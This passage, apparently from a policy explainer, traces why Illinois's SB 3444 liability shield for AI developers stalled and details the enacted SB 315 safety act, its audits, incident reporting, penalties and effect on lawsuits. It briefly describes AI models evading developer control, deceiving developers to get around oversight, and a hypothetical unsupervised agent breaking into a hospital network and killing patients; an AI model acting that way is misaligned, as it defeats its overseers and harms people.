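The extensions were probably routine rather than a sign of growing support. The last one came on 15 May, two days after Cunningham had presented the Senate Democrats' main AI bills without SB 3444, and in the same week that OpenAI disowned the liability shield.

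The bill's return to Assignments was also automatic, and no senator voted against the bill. Rule 3-9(a) sends back any bill that misses its committee deadline, unless the Senate suspends the deadline or Assignments makes a written exception.

No other senator formally joined Cunningham in supporting the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed him as the only sponsor in early April, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, still listed one sponsor in mid-July. Many bills have a single sponsor, but a member of the leadership who wanted to pass a contested bill would normally look for others. The record also contains no amendment, although Cunningham could have offered to narrow the shield after critics attacked it.

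### The April hearings

The subcommittee met on 9 and 10 April to hear testimony. Cutinello reported that Cunningham said the goal was to find the best path forward on AI, consumer protection and data centers. On 9 April, Cunningham presented SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI.

That settled a question about the bill's origin. In March, Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground* had noted that SB 3444 closely resembled an idea floated by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Neither OpenAI nor Cunningham's office had answered Transformer's request for comment.

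These were subject-matter hearings, at which senators discuss bills without voting on them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), the official notice for the second day, lists 46 bills under "Subject Matter", including SB 3444, and none under the heading for bills that could receive a vote.

Other senators wanted to increase AI companies' liability instead. Sue Rezin, a Republican, presented a bill to hold companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information leads to physical or financial harm. Rachel Ventura, a Democrat, presented one that would define AI as a product. Another of Ventura's bills, SB 3502, would have let victims bring class actions against AI developers. Transformer called SB 3444 "practically the inverse" of SB 3502. Ventura told Transformer that some fear of lawsuits might encourage companies to do more research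 before releasing their products.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued for regulation at the hearing. He told senators that at least three leading AI companies had disclosed that their models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. He was speaking about AI rules in general, but SB 3444's weapons clause covers large attacks of that kind. The companies' own disclosures therefore made the harm covered by the shield seem less remote.

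### How OpenAI's position changed

Anthropic announced its opposition in the week after the hearings. Experts who spoke to Munis already thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, because it was weak on corporate liability and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. The state had banned AI therapy the year before, for example.

In a cautious reply to Munis, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, and pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks that included penalties for noncompliance. The spokesperson said the company hoped state laws would inform a national framework. The reply, as Munis reports it, did not defend the liability shield.

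Meanwhile, lawmakers were negotiating in private. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in the talks. The main result was SB 315, a safety and transparency bill with no liability shield. On 13 May, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said the company supported it.

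Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444 in April, sent the Senate written testimony that same week. "[W]e do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote, according to Transformer. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety and offered a path toward national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken that as an endorsement.

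Her account may be accurate about what she said in April. Her reported testimony was about inconsistent state rules, and OpenAI's reply to Munis also avoided the shield. But the company had told Wired that it supported SB 3444's approach, and the shield was central to the bill.

The explanation is even harder to accept because, without the shield, SB 3444 would require almost nothing of developers. Publication is optional, and the European and federal options, which might have served as a path toward common standards, are just other ways to qualify for the shield. OpenAI could have supported a disclosure bill while staying neutral on an attached liability clause, but SB 3444 makes disclosure a condition of the shield.

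One reader of Transformer's article made a similar objection, commenting that Niedermeyer's remark about silence was "doing extraordinary work as a sentence". The reader pointed out that OpenAI had testified for a bill containing a liability shield and was now presenting its silence about the shield as neutrality.

Others cared more about OpenAI's new position. Wisor called it "very good" that two frontier developers were endorsing third-party audits, which SB 315 would require. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim considered the change positive whether OpenAI had gained a new appreciation of the stakes or Lehane was simply "reading the room". OpenAI told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that it would do all it could to get SB 315 enacted.

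A more cynical explanation appeared in a reader comment on *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois politics blog Capitol Fax. The commenter suggested that technology reporters did not understand the practice of filing a bill with "best-case-scenario language to establish negotiating space". On this view, OpenAI never expected to get the shield and asked for it so that it could give it up later.

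The theory that the company used the shield as a bargaining position is plausible, since companies often open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. But the commenter offered no evidence for it, and it conflicts with Niedermeyer's account that the company took no position on the shield.

### Why did the bill stall?

Cunningham's published remarks about the May package don't explain why he left SB 3444 out, so we can only infer his reasons. There are four main possible explanations.

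Public opposition made the bill harder to defend. Anthropic criticized it, and in a February poll by Impact Research, nine in ten of the Illinois Democrats and independents surveyed opposed exempting AI companies from legal liability. Two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll, and people are likely to answer no to a question about "exempting" companies. Even so, such a lopsided result would worry most Democratic senators in a state their party controls.

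But the timing suggests that opposition was not the only reason the bill stalled. SB 3444 had already been in the subcommittee for almost two months, without gaining a second sponsor or an amendment, when Anthropic publicly criticized it.

Governor JB Pritzker's remarks suggest that he would have been hard to win over on a liability shield. When he signaled that he would sign SB 315, he said that Illinois was "leading the nation in holding Big Tech accountable", according to Government Technology. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) covers the signing on 6 July, where Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, according to Audacy.

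That is close to the critics' case against SB 3444. But Pritzker was talking about SB 315, and he made both remarks after SB 3444 had gone back to the Assignments Committee. They suggest how he might have handled the bill, but they don't show that he helped stop it. His office could have warned Cunningham privately, though neither remark is evidence that it did.

The evidence is much stronger that SB 3444 stalled because of a negotiated alternative, SB 315. On 13 May, Cunningham led the announcement of eight AI bills centered on SB 315. He said the package was partly a product of the April hearings (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). The Executive Committee passed SB 315 unanimously the same day. The committee had been assigned SB 3444 in February but never voted on it.

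SB 315 also gave OpenAI much of what it had said it wanted from SB 3444. In April, Niedermeyer had complained about inconsistent state requirements. SB 315 largely followed the laws of California and New York, and O'Leary praised the three states for creating "a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI had little reason to keep fighting for SB 3444 once it could get similar rules in three large states without defending an unpopular shield.

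The negotiations changed the other side's proposal too. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored SB 3261, which combined rules on catastrophic risk with protections for children. She then moved her support to SB 315, which left out the child protections, and told Moore that the change reflected "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore does not report that OpenAI gave up its shield in exchange for Edly-Allen giving up her child safety rules, and the two changes could have happened separately.

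Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, told Schweikert that he and his colleagues wanted to create a "de facto national standard" with California and New York. He estimated that the three states cover about 40% of the US AI market. By May, SB 3444 conflicted with this plan because neither of the other states had given developers a liability shield.

The best-supported explanations for the stall are the negotiated alternative and Cunningham's change of priorities, which are hard to separate. He chaired the hearings and led the resulting package, so he probably treated SB 3444 as one proposal among many and dropped it when one with more support emerged. Opposition probably made that choice easier. The governor's role is the most speculative explanation.

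Most of the other AI bills in the Senate also failed to become part of the package. Lawmakers heard nearly four dozen bills in April and presented eight in May, though some of the eight may have drawn on more than one earlier proposal. In March, Transformer had described many of the state's AI bills as "messaging bills", which lawmakers file to signal their intentions to voters and which rarely leave committee. Since most of these bills stalled, SB 3444's failure to advance needs less explanation than its success would have.

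The package left out two major changes to developers' liability, Ventura's class-action bill to expand it and Cunningham's shield to limit it. Senators could therefore vote for SB 315 without deciding who should pay after an AI disaster, which may help explain its unanimous support in committee.

The Illinois Senate Democrats announced that the Senate had passed the package on a Thursday, apparently 21 May. SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee the next day.

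### Could the bill still pass?

The last entry in both the official record in mid-June and BillTrack50's copy in mid-July is dated 22 May. BillTrack50 listed the bill as in committee, not dead. Both copies predate the autumn veto session, when legislators return mainly to consider bills the governor has rejected but can also pass others. That session was scheduled for 17 to 19 November and 1 to 3 December, according to ICCTA (2026), the state's association of community college trustees.

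Reviving the bill then would have been difficult. The Illinois Constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three different days. SB 3444 had completed one reading in the Senate, so it needed two more there and three in the House. The House can give a bill its first reading on the day the Senate passes it, so the readings would have taken at least four of the six scheduled days, with committee votes in between. Because the legislature would have passed the bill after 31 May, the shield could not have taken effect before June 2027 without a three-fifths vote in both chambers.

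Assignments could have started the process by sending the bill to a committee again. If it refused, the Senate's rules offered a much harder route. Cunningham would have had to file a motion signed by three-fifths of the Democrats and three-fifths of the Republicans, a total of at least 36 senators in a full chamber. Each signer would also have had to sponsor the bill. Even then, the motion would only have moved SB 3444 to a committee.

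The shield could also return under another bill number, because legislators can save time by replacing the text of a bill that has already advanced. Moore describes all eight bills in the May package as amended Senate bills, which is why SB 315 has a much lower number than the proposals filed in February. Anyone watching for a new liability shield would therefore have to check amendments to other AI bills as well as SB 3444's page.

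Little time remains for SB 3444. ICCTA expected a "lame duck" session, held after an election but before the new members take office, before the 105th General Assembly begins on 13 January 2027. Illinois bills can carry over from the first year of a General Assembly to the second, but not into the next General Assembly, so SB 3444 will die when the 104th ends unless both chambers have passed it by then. Such measures usually end this way. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021), for example, lists as dead a resolution from an earlier General Assembly whose last recorded step was referral to Assignments.

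Cunningham or any other legislator could refile the same text in 2027. The bill would get a new number and start over at first reading, and its sponsor would need a new backer for the shield unless OpenAI changed its position again.

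## What did Illinois enact instead?

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year, and it gives them no immunity in return. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), though Latham & Watkins dates the signing to 7 July. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

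### Who and what the Act covers

The enacted law applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total. Unlike SB 3444, the law has no alternative threshold based on cost.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

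The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
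- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, so it probably wouldn't cover the case of the chemists who asked a model to tidy up a library recipe. Its list of crimes is also shorter than SB 3444's, which includes any crime of negligence.

The hospital outage, in which an unsupervised agent broke into a network and 120 patients died, would probably count as a cyberattack under SB 315. Passing that threshold would only give the developer more to assess and report. The victims would keep claims that they would lose under SB 3444.

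### What a large developer must do

From 1 January 2028, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics. Several, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, were also in SB 3444's safety protocol. SB 315 adds the company's internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally, including that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore applies to a model that escapes during testing, before any release, whereas SB 3444 mostly covered what a developer did at or before release.

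SB 315 requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and to keep complying after a model's release. A company that promised to monitor its model but stopped the day after release could keep SB 3444's shield, but it would violate SB 315. The developer must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

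Large developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York also allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days.

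The law defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The state could therefore learn of a theft after the thieves had used the model, when a warning would be much less useful. One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

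Employees who work on these risks may report dangers or violations to the state, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. The Act separately amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners and pay a share of the program's running costs. Transparency and incident reports are required from the same date, because the Act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could give the impression that all of these duties start in 2028.

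### What the auditor checks

The annual audit is the main difference between SB 315 and the laws it copies. MultiState reports that advocates pushed for audits in California and New York, but that neither state's final law included them. It adds that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build enough auditing expertise.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may keep the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

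The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements and assess its internal controls. The audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do. The auditor need not decide whether the company's risk thresholds are safe, so a developer with a badly chosen threshold could pass. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one, a weakness the Act shares with SB 3444.

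The Act requires developers to give the state only the redacted audit report, but it also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests. The Attorney General might obtain an unredacted report in an investigation.

Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. That is a fair description for the auditor, but the public and the state still have to trust the auditor about anything the developer redacts.

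### How much a violation costs

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident, hire an auditor or follow their own framework, and to those that make prohibited false statements. The Act also places duties on smaller frontier developers, but the section on these penalties does not mention those developers.

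These penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The safety filter in the earlier example cost $5 million and prevented $16 million of expected harm. A developer that promised the filter in its framework and then skipped it would pay at most $1 million for a first violation. The penalty alone would not make the filter worth buying, but the prospect of negligence damages would.

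### Where SB 315 came from

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had two earlier bills on frontier AI, SB 3261 and SB 3312. Most of the text of the new bill, SB 315, came from SB 3312, although Moore's account of the negotiations describes her moving from SB 3261 to SB 315.

The version of SB 3312 published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same title, supervising agency and ten framework topics as SB 315, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. SB 3312 was largely copied from California's SB 53. One clause refers to reporting incidents "to the State of California", which the drafters evidently forgot to change.

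But SB 3312 had no audit requirement and no section on whistleblowers. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had a yearly audit and an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. A small mistake in SB 315 may also come from SB 3261. SB 315 keeps employee reports "made under Section 30" out of public records, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. In SB 3261, they were in Section 30. The mistake could instead come from an earlier draft of SB 315 that used the same numbering.

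Representative Daniel Didech's *HB3506* had already included a yearly audit in 2025. In 2026, Didech also filed a House bill with the same title as SB 3261, and he later became the House sponsor of SB 315.

SB 315 combines the California-based text of SB 3312 with an audit requirement like the one in SB 3261, and it matches New York's reporting deadline and penalties. The final law is tougher on deadlines and penalties than both of Edly-Allen's earlier bills, which would have allowed 15 days for most incident reports and capped penalties for large frontier developers at $1 million per violation.

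### What the negotiations left out

The most visible omission was the child-safety rules in SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported. The bill covered chatbots that had at least one million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. Providers with at least $25 million in revenue would have had to publish a child-protection plan and report a child's death or injury within 15 days if it resulted from a risk the bill covered. Those risks involved chatbot behavior that would count as intentionally or recklessly harming a child if a human did it. The Attorney General could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, but the bill would not have created a new claim for the child's family.

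SB 315 omits two rules that were in SB 3261, a less visible change that matters more for catastrophes. SB 3261 prohibited a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk". It also required the developer to have a safety plan that would prevent such a risk if carried out. If a company's tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company's framework allowed release anyway, SB 3261 would have let the state argue that the release was illegal. Under SB 315, the company would be in compliance if it followed its framework and reported the results honestly.

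New York made a similar change when it amended the RAISE Act, replacing the June 2025 version's ban on unreasonably risky releases with California's disclosure model.

SB 3261 would also have had auditors identify promises too unclear to check, which would have addressed the incentive to write a vague plan, and judge whether redactions were reasonable. The Attorney General could have inspected the unredacted audit on request, and a theft of model weights would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. SB 315 contains none of these provisions.

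Lawmakers dropped SB 3312's proposed public computing center, called ILCompute, and its yearly review of the bill's definitions. SB 315 instead calls for an annual report from the Emergency Management Agency, starting by January 2029, that may include recommended changes to the law.

### How it passed, and who supported it

SB 315 began as an unrelated bill that Senator Don Harmon filed in January 2025 to make technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* and LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Senate gave it two of its three readings, then returned it to the Assignments Committee in April 2025 under Rule 3-9(a), the same rule that later stopped SB 3444. The committee revived it on 7 May 2026. Four days later, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text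 with AI rules.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Republicans in both chambers joined as sponsors, as did Bill Cunningham, who sponsored SB 3444.

SB 3312 was in the same subcommittee as SB 3444, under the same deadlines. It gained ten co-sponsors there, while SB 3444 gained none. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, SB 3312 also went back to Assignments on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed much of its text under another bill number.

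OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI, which had disowned SB 3444's shield in May, gave its reasons in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He listed the essential elements as a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and did not include a liability shield.

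Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and wanted federal experts to handle highly technical reviews. He hoped that federal testing would prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Tort law is a form of accountability afterward, so this suggests a continuing preference for other tools, but that is much weaker than asking for immunity.

Supporters who wanted more called the bill "only the first step", according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). TechNet warned in April, before SB 315 took shape, that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier". That warning applies to the bill's audit requirement, which neither of the other two states has. Large developers can probably afford the audit easily, and small ones are exempt.

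### The four measures compared

California's SB 53 came first. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, describes its provisions for safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and whistleblower protections. It lists among the bill's backers Encode and the Secure AI Project, which later commissioned the Illinois poll on exempting AI companies from liability. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same core duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it lacks whistleblower provisions. The amended act's maximum penalties are a tenth of those in the June 2025 version.

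| | SB 3444 (Illinois, proposed) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 315 | Same as SB 315 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 315 | Same as SB 315 |
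| Duty or condition | Condition for the shield: publish a protocol and transparency report, or follow other accepted rules | Duty: publish and follow a framework, and publish transparency reports | Duty: much the same as SB 315 | Duty: much the same as SB 315 |
| Incident reports | None | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No audit requirement | No audit requirement |
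| Maximum penalties | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Private lawsuits | Bars negligence and strict liability claims for critical harms | No new right to sue, and existing claims remain | No new right to sue, and no shield | No new right to sue, and no shield |

### What SB 315 does to lawsuits

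Two clauses of SB 315 deal with private lawsuits. Under Section 25(d), the Act does not "establish a private right of action", so a victim cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. Under Section 30, the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

The first clause still lets people sue AI developers for harm. It stops them from suing over a violation of SB 315 itself, which only the attorney general can punish. If a similar law required heater manufacturers to file an annual test certificate, a customer whose house burned down could not sue over a missing certificate, but could still sue because the heater was defective or the company was careless. SB 3444 would have taken away the second kind of claim.

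In the hospital outage, the 120 families could therefore sue the developer for negligence, strict product liability or recklessness, and they might recover $600 million. If the developer had also broken its framework, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That money would go into a fund run by the Attorney General, not to the families. SB 315 creates no compensation fund and does not require insurance, so tort law remains the families' main way to get money from the developer.

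The Act could make those lawsuits somewhat easier to win. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence when the statute protects people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. The families could argue that a developer's breach of its framework fits that rule. The developer would reply that Section 25(d) leaves violations to the Attorney General. The families have the better argument, since using a violation as evidence is different from suing over it. HB 3506 would have settled the point, but SB 315 does not.

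Published audits may help the families even before trial by revealing, for example, that managers had ignored a failed test, which is the kind of fact needed to prove recklessness. Incident reports will be harder to get because SB 315 exempts them from public-records requests, but the families could still ask the developer for its copy during discovery.

Compliance may also help the developer, which could show the jury a clean audit as evidence of reasonable care. But the audit would not defeat the negligence claim outright, whereas SB 3444's shield would have.

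A future legislature could still revive the shield. Section 30 protects existing claims only from SB 315, and a later law could remove them. If the shield were revived, the largest developers would have little more to do to qualify, because SB 315 will already have made them publish most of what SB 3444 required.
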